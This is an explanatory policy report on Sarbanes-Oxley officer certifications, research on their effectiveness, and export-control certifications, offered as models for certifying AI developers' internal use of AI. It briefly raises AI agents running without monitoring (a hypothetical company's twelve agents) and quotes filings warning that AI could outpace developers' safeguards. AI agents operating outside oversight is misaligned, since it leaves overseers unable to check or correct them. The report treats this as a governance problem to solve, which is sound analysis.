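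The best place to catch the error is Dublin, where a second employee should compare the entry with the contract before the subsidiary closes its books. At year end, the subsidiary's finance manager signs a sub-certification addressed to Larkfield's group controller, who heads accounting. She might state that Dublin recorded revenue according to group policy, that she knows of no side agreements with customers, and that she has reported every control failure and suspected fraud. Managers of the other subsidiaries sign similar statements, and the controller relies on them when he signs his own for the chief financial officer.

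Sarbanes-Oxley does not require sub-certifications. The SEC left each company to design its own process, and many chose to use sub-certifications because their top executives cannot check every contract. A good sub-certification covers facts that the manager can check herself. If the Dublin manager has to list every contract worth more than $5 million and the period over which Larkfield will provide the service, the mistake is obvious. If she only has to confirm that the accounts are accurate, she may sign in a minute. If forty managers did the same, the chief executive would learn almost nothing from their assurances.

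The figure next goes to Larkfield's disclosure committee, a group of senior staff who decide what is material and what the report must include. The SEC recommended such a committee but did not require one. The committee might notice that Larkfield's deferred revenue, the money received for services still owed, had barely changed even though a customer had paid in advance for a large contract.

Internal auditors, who are Larkfield's own employees, test whether the controls work. They might discover that the second employee in Dublin routinely approves entries without opening the contracts. The outside auditor also examines a sample of large transactions, reads the contracts and may ask the customer to confirm the terms, but does this in full only once a year. For quarterly reports, the outside auditor does a more limited review, mostly by asking questions and making comparisons, so a similar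 error in March could survive until the following winter.

The auditor reports serious problems directly to the audit committee, so an executive cannot easily hide them from the board. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign only after that. Neither has seen the bank's contract, and both rely on the work of perhaps a few dozen people, each of whom should be able to explain one part of the figure.

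That chain may weaken as companies automate their accounts. Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number*, describes a client whose automated system approved payments that met every rule but overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others because the underlying payment data were wrong. Sampath argues that an officer has little basis for certifying a figure when a language model produced it and nobody can explain how. His evidence comes from his own consulting work, so it is a poor guide to how common the problem is. But AI developers will obviously be tempted to use their own models for bookkeeping, and a model that proposed the $24 million entry could not sign a sub-certification for it.

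### What the signature depends on

The chain works as well as it does partly because other institutions support it, starting with accounting standards. These standards determine how much of the $24 million belongs in this year's revenue, so an accountant can show that Dublin's figure is wrong. No comparable standard defines when an AI agent counts as "monitored".

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate outside auditors. The Board inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Larkfield pays its auditor and could hire a different one, which gives the auditor a reason to be agreeable, but knowing that an inspector may later read its working papers encourages the auditor to examine the Dublin contract properly.

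Investors can sue if a false report costs them money. In a fraud case they generally have to prove at least recklessness, but they don't have to wait for the SEC to act, and when losses are large, the possible recovery can pay for a thorough investigation. Nobody outside government has a similar right under the New York and Illinois AI laws. Investors' right to sue may be weakening. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up a listing because a company's charter forces shareholders into private arbitration, and Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* lists curbing class actions among the current chairman's aims.

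Finally, the system relies on employees to report problems. Audit committees must provide a confidential, anonymous way for staff to raise concerns about accounting, and listed companies may not retaliate against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Since 2010 the SEC has also been able to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with more than $1 million in penalties. An accountant who reported the Dublin entry would be well protected, but an engineer who reported Larkfield's twelve unmonitored agents would be protected only if he reasonably believed the company was also deceiving its shareholders or breaking an SEC rule.

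### Which AI developers' executives already sign

Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all listed their shares long before they trained frontier models, and their chief executives and finance chiefs have signed both certificates for years. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026.

Anthropic filed its public registration statement on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The offer price valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

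| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Do its top executives sign the certificates? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Listed for many years | Yes, four times a year |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed in June 2026 | Yes, starting with its first quarterly report as a listed company |
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | Yes, probably starting with its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027 |
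| OpenAI | Private | No |

A company filing to list its shares does not need either certificate, because both apply only to periodic reports. Executives still sign the registration statement, and investors can sue the signers if it contained a material falsehood. An executive can avoid liability by showing that she made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Such a suit is easier for investors than proving fraud, because they don't have to show that anyone lied. The executive risks only damages in a civil case, since a prison sentence would require proof of a crime.

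Enforcement at Anthropic depends more on the audit committee and the courts, because ordinary shareholders cannot outvote management if they distrust a report. The founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a "controlled company", a status that exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. Audit committee members must still be independent after a short transition period.

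### Do the certificates cover safety and internal use?

Sarbanes-Oxley certification covers AI safety in part, because disclosure controls apply to everything a company must put in its reports to investors, including risk factors. Anthropic's registration statement, which devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, gives some idea of what its annual reports may contain. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that Anthropic's models contribute to its research. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports another warning from the filing, that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate". If Anthropic repeats these passages in its annual report, its chief executive and chief financial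 officer will certify them.

Whether the report must include a fact about internal use depends on how important that fact is to investors. A reasonable investor in Larkfield might not care about twelve unmonitored agents that caused no loss, even though a state safety official would. That could change as developers' businesses come to depend more on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. On that reading, a serious failure of internal monitoring could force Anthropic to halt its most valuable work, and investors would want to know about it.

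Another weakness of risk factors is that companies mostly write them as possibilities. Larkfield could truthfully report that "our monitoring may fail to cover every internal agent" without mentioning the twelve. Courts have let investors sue when a company described something as a mere possibility after it had already happened, but the investors must still show that the event was material.

The SEC has occasionally taken a broad view of what information disclosure controls must collect. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, including one that it lacked a proper system for passing complaints of workplace misconduct to the people who wrote its reports. The SEC reasoned that those people needed the complaints to assess the company's stated risk of failing to keep skilled staff. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer whose engineers'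 safety complaints never reach its disclosure committee. But one commissioner dissented, and the SEC's present leadership wants disclosure to focus more narrowly on financial importance, so the agency seems unlikely to bring a similar case soon.

Whether officers must certify a statement also depends on the document it appears in. If Larkfield put the sentence "We monitor every internal agent that has access to our training code" in its annual report, its top two officers would have to certify the report. They would not have to certify the same sentence in the internal-use summary the company sends to California, because that summary is not an SEC filing. Blog posts and speeches don't need a certificate either, although the general ban on securities fraud still applies if they deceive investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported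 that on Anthropic's first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would not rush to train or release a system before it was confident the system was safe. No Sarbanes-Oxley certificate covers that promise. The reports that companies file with the SEC between quarterly reports to announce major events also need no officer's certificate, though disclosure controls must cover them.

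### Would the SEC's 2026 proposals mean fewer signatures?

The SEC's proposed rule *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), file S7-2026-15, would let a listed company replace its quarterly reports with a single six-month report called Form 10-S. This would halve the number of certified reports the company files, from four a year to two (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S*, 2026). Both certificates would still accompany Form 10-S, according to the law firm SRFC, and a company could not switch between the two schedules mid-year.

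The delay could matter for internal use. Suppose Larkfield, by now one of the larger listed companies, files its annual report at the start of March and two weeks later discovers a material failure in its agent monitoring. Today it would have to update its risk factors in a certified report by about May 10. On the six-month schedule, the deadline would be about August 9. Larkfield could still publish quarterly results in an earnings release, but no officer would have to certify the release. The officers would also evaluate disclosure controls for certification twice a year instead of four times.

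A separate proposal from May 2026 could affect newly listed AI developers more. It would require an auditor's opinion on internal controls only for companies that have more than $2 billion of publicly held shares and have been reporting for at least 60 months. Anthropic exceeds the size threshold several hundred times over, but it only listed in November. Under the present rules, its auditor would probably first give that opinion in the annual report for 2027. Under the proposal, the opinion would not be due before the report for 2031, and until then Anthropic's executives would certify their financial controls without it.

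Neither proposal had become law by late November 2026. At that time, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) projected that the SEC would adopt final versions of its main disclosure reforms in early 2027. Until it does, listed developers must keep filing certified reports every quarter.

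## Did Sarbanes-Oxley certification make company reports more truthful?

Company accounts probably became more reliable after 2002, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from certification, because nearly all listed companies had to start certifying at the same time and the same Act changed the rules for auditors and boards. Researchers have looked for an effect in share prices, corrected accounts and opinion surveys. Prosecutors have had little success using the criminal penalty in court.

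### Share prices and the oath of August 2002

The closest thing to an experiment was an SEC order issued on June 27, 2002, a month before Congress passed the Act. It required the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent annual and quarterly reports were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. Most companies had until August 14. The SEC posted the sworn statements on its website as they arrived, so researchers could see how each company's share price moved on the day its statements were posted.

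They used event studies, which compare a share's actual return with the return expected from its usual relationship to the market. If a share that normally tracks the market rises 1.8% on a day when the market rises 1%, the extra 0.8% is its abnormal return.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no significant abnormal returns for companies that certified or for those that did not, and called certification a "non-event". Haslem later told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were bankrupt or already had well-known accounting problems, which supports his explanation. The SEC (2002) counted 16 companies whose officers did not certify.

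Banks seem to have been different. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, looked at 40 large US banking groups covered by the order, all of which certified. The first two, North Fork and Hibernia, did so on July 31, and their shares gained an average of 2.2% to 2.45% more than expected. Shares of banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, by roughly half a percent. In Hirtle's explanation, investors had doubted whether banks could certify at all, and the first two certifications removed much of the doubt about the rest. Adding each bank's gain on July 31 to its gain on its own certification day gives a total of 0.85% to 1%.

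Both studies can be right. A bank's main assets are loans, and outsiders can't easily tell which borrowers will repay, so investors may have learned more from a bank executive's oath than from a supermarket executive's. Consistent with this, Hirtle found larger gains at banks with more business and commercial property loans, and at banks whose credit the two main rating agencies graded differently. The studies also used different dates. Bhattacharya and his colleagues looked for a reaction around each company's own certification date, and on that measure alone Hirtle's banks gained only 0.2% to 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Her result depends on also counting July 31, the day after President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. She found no similar rise at the 25 next-largest banking groups, which the order did not cover. This makes a general rally in bank shares a less likely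 explanation, though those groups were much smaller.

Other researchers also disagreed about the wider sample. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies that certified. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, found that the reaction was more favourable when the chief executive owned more shares or sat on other companies' boards, so investors may have considered who was certifying.

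In *Taking the Oath*, Griffin and Lont (2003) measured how far prices moved in either direction and found unusually large movements when the SEC issued its order, when Congress passed the Act and when companies first certified. They objected that Bhattacharya and his colleagues had counted days around the oath as part of the normal period, which makes an effect harder to detect. They also objected that the earlier study had not allowed for companies that announced their profits at about the same time. These criticisms are reasonable, but larger price swings don't show that investors trusted the accounts more. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost.

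A more basic limitation of all these studies is that the order asked executives to swear to reports their companies had already written, so it could reveal something about old accounts but could not make them more accurate. A signature was also weak evidence that the accounts were accurate. In August 2002, Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the Alabama hospital chain HealthSouth, and the company's finance chief swore to an annual report that showed about $434 million of pre-tax income for 2001. The SEC later alleged that the true figure was about $9 million.

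### Did the accounts improve?

It is unclear whether executives produced more accurate reports once they knew they would have to sign them. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act and concluded that the quality of financial reporting appears to have risen, but that the research gives only weak grounds for crediting the Act, let alone any one part of it.

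Several other things changed in the same few years. The Act also created the new audit regulator, strengthened audit committees, required audits of financial controls, and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Stock exchanges tightened their rules on boards. The collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also frightened people who might otherwise have approved doubtful figures. If Larkfield had been listed then and its revenue figures had become more accurate in 2004, any of these changes could have been responsible.

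Researchers have had more success measuring the effect of the audit of financial controls, because small companies are exempt from it and can be compared with similar companies just above the size threshold. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham 2025), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, cites a study that did this. Companies required to have the audit reported lower accruals, which are entries for income or costs recorded before any cash changes hands. Managers can use accruals to flatter profits, so lower accruals suggest less manipulation. But executives on both sides of the threshold sign the same certificates, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of signing.

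Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are the most visible measure of error. Cunningham reports that they peaked at 1,788 in 2006 and that there were 479 in 2024, 10% more than the year before. He sees their persistence as a sign that the Act has not materially reduced reporting errors. But restatements have fallen 73% since the peak, which deserves more weight than he gives it. The number of public companies has dropped by only about 40% since the Act, so a shrinking market explains only part of the decline.

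Even so, restatements are hard to use as a measure of honesty because they count only the errors that someone finds. If Larkfield discovered after two years that its Dublin subsidiary had recorded $24 million of revenue too early, the restatement would be evidence of both the original bad accounting and the later good checking. The surge in restatements after 2002 could mean that accounts got worse, or that executives and auditors had become more nervous and found old mistakes.

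Cunningham also testified that between 2013 and 2022, only 8% to 26% of management's reports on financial controls identified the relevant problem before a material restatement, while 50% to 60% did so afterwards. Officers certify that they have evaluated their companies' controls, but in these cases the evaluation usually missed the relevant weakness. However, the sample includes only companies that had to restate, so it leaves out those whose executives found a weakness in time to avoid a restatement.

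*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) comes closer to isolating the effect of signing. It looked at companies whose executives certified the accounts voluntarily and found that they were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their profits. Signing may have made the executives more careful, but executives with clean accounts also had less to fear from signing. If that explains the difference, certification would help investors identify honest companies without making any company more honest, and it would stop helping once every company had to sign.

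In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) examined certification along with three of the Act's other governance rules and wanted Congress to make such rules optional. Certification would then still work as a signal, but a company with something to hide would not sign.

### What auditors, directors and bankers thought

Supporters of certification often cite opinion surveys. *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety*, an essay by Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, reports that 68% of auditors in a 2006 survey thought the certification requirement had improved the integrity of financial reporting. The essay does not name the survey, but it was probably a study by the accounting professors Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnie Wright, who questioned auditors that year about corporate governance after the Act.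 The match is not certain because CFO magazine's description of the study does not include the 68% figure.

If this is the right study, the 68% figure comes from interviews that Cohen and his colleagues held with only 30 managers and partners at three of the four largest audit firms. No whole number out of 30 rounds to 68%, so a few people probably didn't answer the question (19 out of 28 would give that figure). These auditors knew the work well, but they were not a random sample, and the Act had brought their firms a great deal of business.

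The essay also mentions a similar survey of directors, probably *The effectiveness of SOX regulation* by Cohen, Hayes and colleagues. They interviewed 22 experienced directors, who thought audit committees had become better at monitoring and credited the rules on financial expertise and internal controls. Favourable opinions of the Act are therefore not necessarily opinions about officers' signatures. The same applies to a survey of 1,001 investors reported by the Journal of Accountancy (2007), in which 56% called the Act a good idea.

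*The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley* (Engebretson and Meier, 2011) reports a postal survey about certification specifically. Bankers, financial analysts, public accountants, accounting teachers and internal auditors returned 308 usable replies, a response rate of about 21%. The table gives the lowest and highest average answers among the five groups, where 1 means "strongly agree", 3 is neutral and 5 means "strongly disagree".

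| Statement about certification | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
|---|---|---|
| It makes companies better at identifying risks and controlling operations | 2.27 (internal auditors) | 2.96 (bankers) |
| It ensures that reports contain no material falsehood or omission | 3.51 (internal auditors) | 3.95 (public accountants) |
| Its costs outweigh its benefits | 2.34 (bankers) | 3.50 (accounting teachers) |
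| Top executives cannot know what is happening in all their operations | 2.31 (bankers) | 2.84 (internal auditors) |
| Executives will find new ways to protect their personal assets | 1.86 (bankers) | 2.43 (accounting teachers) |

All five groups surveyed disagreed that certification "ensures" accurate reports, but even someone who believed it had halved the number of false reports would have to disagree with that wording. The answers about risk and control are more useful, because an internal auditor can see whether managers have started asking more questions, while no respondent could see how many frauds remained hidden. Bankers, who rely on these reports when they lend, were the least impressed on almost every question.

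### What the Act costs

The cost is much easier to measure than the benefit. Cunningham puts the average first-year cost at $7.3 million for larger companies and $1.5 million for smaller ones. Recent compliance budgets average about $1.6 million and 11,800 hours of work a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1.6 million is about 0.3% of revenue. Smaller companies have more reason to complain, because those with less than $1 billion of publicly held shares still pay about $1 million a year.

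Cunningham also blames the Act in part for the fall in the number of public companies from about 6,500 to 4,000, although he accepts that mergers and the growth of private lending contributed. Coates and Srinivasan judged the evidence on such indirect costs inconclusive, and found that direct costs fell after the audit regulator relaxed its rules in 2007. They think critics have an advantage in public debate because they can quote the direct costs in dollars, while nobody can reliably estimate how much money the Act saved by preventing fraud.

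Most of this criticism concerns the audit of financial controls. Cunningham thinks the audit rewards companies for documenting their controls and draws effort away from checking the accounts. He wants to rely more on officer certificates and board oversight instead, because he thinks the trouble usually starts with dishonest executives rather than auditors. The SEC's May 2026 proposal would move in that direction by exempting more companies from the audit while keeping the certificates. But an executive who intends to deceive investors will probably sign a false certificate, and the control audit is one way someone else might catch her.

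### The trial of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth was the first case in which prosecutors could use section 906, the criminal provision on false certificates, against a chief executive. The company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion over several years. Weston Smith, its finance chief for part of that time, later testified that he had resisted signing a false report in August 2002 but eventually signed it. He went to the authorities in March 2003.

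Having to sign the certificate seems to have frightened Smith, but the false report still went out. The requirement may have helped end the fraud, since he came forward within months. He pleaded guilty to false certification among other charges, as did William Owens, another former finance chief.

Scrushy went to trial in Birmingham, Alabama, in January 2005. His lawyers had argued that section 906 was too vague to be constitutional, but the judge disagreed. Prosecutors had his signature, recordings that Owens had secretly made of him, and testimony from all five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs. The defence said these men had run the fraud behind Scrushy's back and were blaming him in return for shorter sentences. On June 28, 2005, the jury acquitted him of all 36 charges, including false certification.

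Nobody disputed that the reports were false or that Scrushy had signed them. The jury had to decide whether he knew they were false, which his signature could not prove. In 2009, in a shareholder civil suit with a lower standard of proof, an Alabama judge found that Scrushy had known about the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay HealthSouth about $2.9 billion.

Prosecutors have seldom charged anyone under section 906 since then, and they usually add it to charges of securities or wire fraud. An exact total would understate its use, because prosecutors may drop the charge in a plea deal or mention it only in negotiations. They also have little reason to rely on it. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, the same as the higher maximum under section 906, and applies whether or not the defendant signed a particular form. For either charge, prosecutors must show that the defendant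 knew about the deception.

### Civil cases over false certificates

The SEC has an easier task because civil cases require less proof. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a complaint against a chief executive named Kushner, who allegedly signed both a company report and its certificate without reading either. If he did, his statement that he had reviewed the report was false even if he believed the accounts were accurate. But the complaint also alleged wildly inaccurate accounts and forged auditors' reports, which fits Zito's finding that the SEC seldom brings a case over a false certificate alone.

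For years it was unclear whether a false certificate was a separate violation. The question reached a federal appeals court in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a case about Basin Water, a California maker of water-treatment equipment. The SEC accused its former chief executive, Peter Jensen, and finance chief, Thomas Tekulve, of reporting revenue that the company had not earned. A trial judge ruled for both men. He held that the SEC's rule required officers to sign certificates but did not let the agency bring a separate claim when a certificate was false.

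The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, overturned the judgment. It held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false or misleading statements as well as those who fail to certify. Otherwise an officer could have satisfied the rule by signing a false certificate. But the certificate still includes the words "based on my knowledge", so an officer who sincerely believed the accounts may have a defense.

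Section 304 of the Act applies when a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct. The chief executive and finance chief must then repay their bonuses, and any profits from selling the company's shares, for the twelve months after the false report. The Ninth Circuit also held that they owe this money even if the misconduct was someone else's. If Larkfield's Dublin manager had falsified the $24 million sale and Larkfield had to restate, its chief executive could lose a year's bonus without the SEC having to prove that she knew about it. That gives her a reason to check on the Dublin office even if she never expects to face a criminal charge.

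### Does rare prosecution mean that the threat works?

The number of prosecutions cannot show whether certification made reports more truthful, because it depends on both how many executives lie and how many of them are caught. If 1,000 companies file certified reports and prosecutors catch one chief executive lying, there is one case whether five lied or 100 did. Supporters of certification can argue that prosecutors bring few cases because few executives now dare to sign a false report, while critics can argue that executives have noticed how rarely anyone is charged and are not deterred.

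To tell these situations apart, someone would have to look for false reports independently of prosecutors. A regulator could choose 100 of the 1,000 companies at random and examine their accounts as thoroughly as it would in a fraud investigation. It would probably find one lying executive or none in the first situation, and about ten in the second. This would be expensive, but it is plausible because the audit regulator already inspects samples of auditors' work.

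Researchers could gather evidence with less work from existing cases. They could look at every restatement in which investigators concluded that a top executive knew of the falsehood, and count how many of those executives prosecutors charged with any crime. The critics would have a stronger case if prosecutors charged almost none of them, but if prosecutors charged most, the small number of section 906 cases would not be a sign of weakness.

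Court rulings offer another test. If executives respond to the threat of punishment, companies' accounts should have become slightly less reliable after Scrushy's acquittal made convictions look harder to win. After the *Jensen* ruling, reliability should have improved more in the western states than elsewhere. Finding no change would be harder to interpret, because many executives may never have heard of either case. Researchers could also look for finance chiefs who delayed a report, corrected a figure or resigned shortly before they had to sign. Smith's hesitation in August 2002 is the sort of evidence they would need, but it became public only after he had gone to the authorities and testified.

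## What do export-control certifications show about conduct that officials rarely see?

US export control relies on signed statements about things officials rarely witness, such as what a buyer abroad does with a chip or what an engineer sees on a colleague's screen. The history of these statements suggests that having to sign can make a company examine its own conduct, but that officials still need other evidence to check the statement against.

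The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

### The statements behind a single sale

Suppose a distributor in Texas wants to sell 50 servers containing controlled AI chips to a company in Malaysia. The distributor first decides whether it needs a licence, usually without any official reviewing that decision. If it needs one, it sends BIS an application that describes the servers, the buyer and the intended use.

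The distributor knows its servers but has only the buyer's word about how they will be used. It asks the buyer to sign an end-use statement, in which the buyer names the final user, states the purpose and typically promises not to resell the servers without permission. BIS requires these statements for some license applications, and many exporters ask for them even when BIS does not.

A lie in either document breaks section 764.2(g) of the export regulations, which BIS publishes in its *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. The section bans any "false or misleading representation, statement, or certification" to a US agency in connection with an export, whether someone makes it directly or "indirectly through any other person". The Malaysian buyer would break the rule by telling the distributor a lie that the distributor then repeated to BIS in good faith. Diaz Trade Law describes a similar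 case in which prosecutors accused several people of giving a US company false end-use information about military rubber boats. The named buyer was a front company in Hong Kong, and the boats were meant for mainland China.

Section 764.2(g) doesn't mention knowledge or intent, so BIS can seek a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. The section also applies to individuals. According to Export Law Blog's *Exporter CEO Fined $52k for Alleged Misrepresentations to BIS Agents*, the agency fined Mark Vorobik, chief executive of the exporter Edco, over a statement he allegedly made to its agents during an investigation.

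A statement to BIS also remains in effect after the company submits it. Anyone who has made one must notify BIS in writing as soon as they receive information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed. The state AI laws do not require such updates to the internal-use summary, although a legislature could require them for an AI certificate. Suppose Larkfield had truthfully reported in July that it monitored every agent, and a research team had then started the twelve unmonitored agents in August. Larkfield could have waited until its next summary to disclose the change.

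Exporters who see a warning sign, which BIS calls a "red flag", must also ask questions and resolve the doubt before shipping. For example, a buyer may refuse to say what the servers are for, or a small bakery may order equipment fit for a data centre. BIS's definition of knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and the agency can infer this awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. Baker Botts' *Beyond the Fine* describes a settlement with the chip company AOS over shipments that ended up with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. BIS concluded that in eleven instances AOS "knew or had reason to know" about a violation. Larkfield's head of research would probably have had knowledge under this definition if she had ignored an engineer's warning about the logs.

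### A signer who may refuse

The State Department runs a separate system for weapons and military technology, and its rules require the signer to be an "empowered official". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the official must work directly for the applicant or its subsidiary, have authority over policy or management, and have the company's written authorization to sign. The official must also understand the export rules and the criminal and civil liability for breaking them, a requirement already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

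The current text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives her independent authority to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, verify that it is legal and check the information in the application. She may also refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Misrepresentation and omission of facts*, a false statement in a document she signs is subject to the federal false-statement law, 18 U.S.C. 1001.

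Sarbanes-Oxley requires senior executives to sign, and a chief executive usually relies on many people below her. An empowered official can be much closer to the work. At Larkfield, the equivalent might be the engineer in charge of monitoring, who would have the right to see the full list of agents and to withhold her signature until someone accounted for the twelve.

However, the company still appoints the empowered official and pays her salary. A manager who wanted to punish her for refusing to sign could pass her over for promotion a year later and give another reason. The definition also doesn't require her to tell the government that she refused, and it doesn't stop the company from asking a second empowered official to sign. She therefore has the most power in a company that wants to obey the law and needs someone to slow down an impatient sales team.

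### What sellers of AI chips to China must certify

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to sell certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers each application on its merits if the exporter certifies a list of facts. Some of these facts are in the exporter's own records, while others concern an overseas data centre.

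| What the exporter certifies or confirms | Who is best placed to know | Check before export |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform no better than the application states | Exporter | An independent US laboratory tests a sample |
| Sales to China won't delay orders from US customers | Exporter | BIS receives supporting data |
| Computing power sold to China is at most half of what US customers have received of the same product | Exporter | BIS receives sales figures |
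| No military or other banned user will get remote access | Buyer | BIS receives the buyer's screening procedures and a list of certain remote users |
| A buyer that rents out the chips won't pass trained model weights (the numbers that make up a model) to undisclosed users | Buyer | The exporter verifies this, through the buyer if necessary |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale, apart from its testing fee. The exporter picks the laboratory, much as an AI developer in Illinois will pick its auditor, but BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. Exporters who use a disqualified laboratory lose the more favourable policy until they choose another, so choosing one with a reputation for leniency would be risky.

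This independent test covers the chip's performance, which is the easiest fact to verify. It can't establish who will later rent the chip, so the exporter depends largely on what the buyer reports. BIS writes that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it considers appropriate, but it doesn't commit to a particular number of checks.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or roughly 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to investigate a Chinese data centre's customers, so the estimate presumably covers little more than filling in the form. The rule requires the certifications from "the applicant" without saying which executive must make them.

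### How false statements about chips came to light

In August 2025 federal prosecutors in California charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions, with sending Nvidia chips to China without a licence. According to the complaint, ALX told a server maker that more than $28 million of equipment was for a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address on the invoice.

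In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and the authorities had started investigating after an anonymous tip.

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York brought a larger case, charging Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro. BIS reports that the servers allegedly passed through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia, but does not explain how investigators discovered the scheme. Liaw was a co-founder, executive vice president and director of Super Micro. If the charges are true, a certificate from even this senior an executive would have been worthless, because he would have been vouching for sales he was helping to disguise.

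BIS also visits buyers to check what has happened to the goods. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries, or about one for every 17 licence applications it handled in the calendar year. It did only 54 of them before the goods shipped. A visit after shipment can't stop the goods from leaving, but it can show that the buyer's statement was false. A buyer who expects a visit has to be ready to show the servers or give a convincing explanation for their absence.

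An AI developer has less excuse than an exporter for a false statement. The Texas distributor can plausibly say that its Malaysian customer deceived it, but Larkfield's statement was about agents its own staff had started on its own machines. A smuggled server, however, is a physical object with a serial number, and it may turn up when a customs officer opens a crate or its new owner asks for a repair. Larkfield could shut down its twelve agents in a minute, and most of the evidence that they had run would be in records it controls.

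### When showing someone a file counts as an export

The "deemed export" rule is the closest match with internal AI use, because the conduct takes place inside the company and nothing crosses a border. Suppose Larkfield designs its own chips and hires an engineer from China on a work visa. In California, a colleague opens the design files for a controlled chip and explains them to her. This counts in law as exporting the technology to China, so Larkfield needed a licence beforehand if sending the files to Beijing would have required one.

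GAO's *Export Controls* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that an employer must determine whether the technology is on the control list, whether sending it to a foreign employee's home country would require a licence, and whether an exception applies. The rule doesn't cover permanent residents or certain protected people, such as those with asylum. Upadhyay (2026), writing for the law firm Buchalter, warns AI and semiconductor companies that ordinary workplace access can require a licence even if no information leaves the United States.

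BIS attaches security conditions to almost all of these licences. A condition might forbid unmonitored use of high-performance computers, which is much like Larkfield's promise to monitor its agents. Commerce told licence holders that it "will monitor" their compliance, but GAO found that it had no programme for doing so. Commerce had started one in fiscal year 2006 and dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. GAO's 2002 report, also titled *Export Controls*, had already found that staff did not regularly visit companies, partly because some conditions were inherently difficult to enforce.

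Commerce's inspector general concluded in 2004 that companies kept receiving licences whether or not they had complied with the conditions on earlier ones. GAO later recorded that Commerce had acted to set up monitoring again, but GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented because Commerce never reported to Congress on its progress.

Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, the Commerce Department fined only 14 companies, a total of about $2.3 million, for letting foreign nationals see controlled technology without permission. The largest fine was $560,000. Over the same years, the government approved about 1.05 million skilled-work visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern. Deemed-export licences, which permit access to controlled technology, covered only about 3,200 people from those countries.

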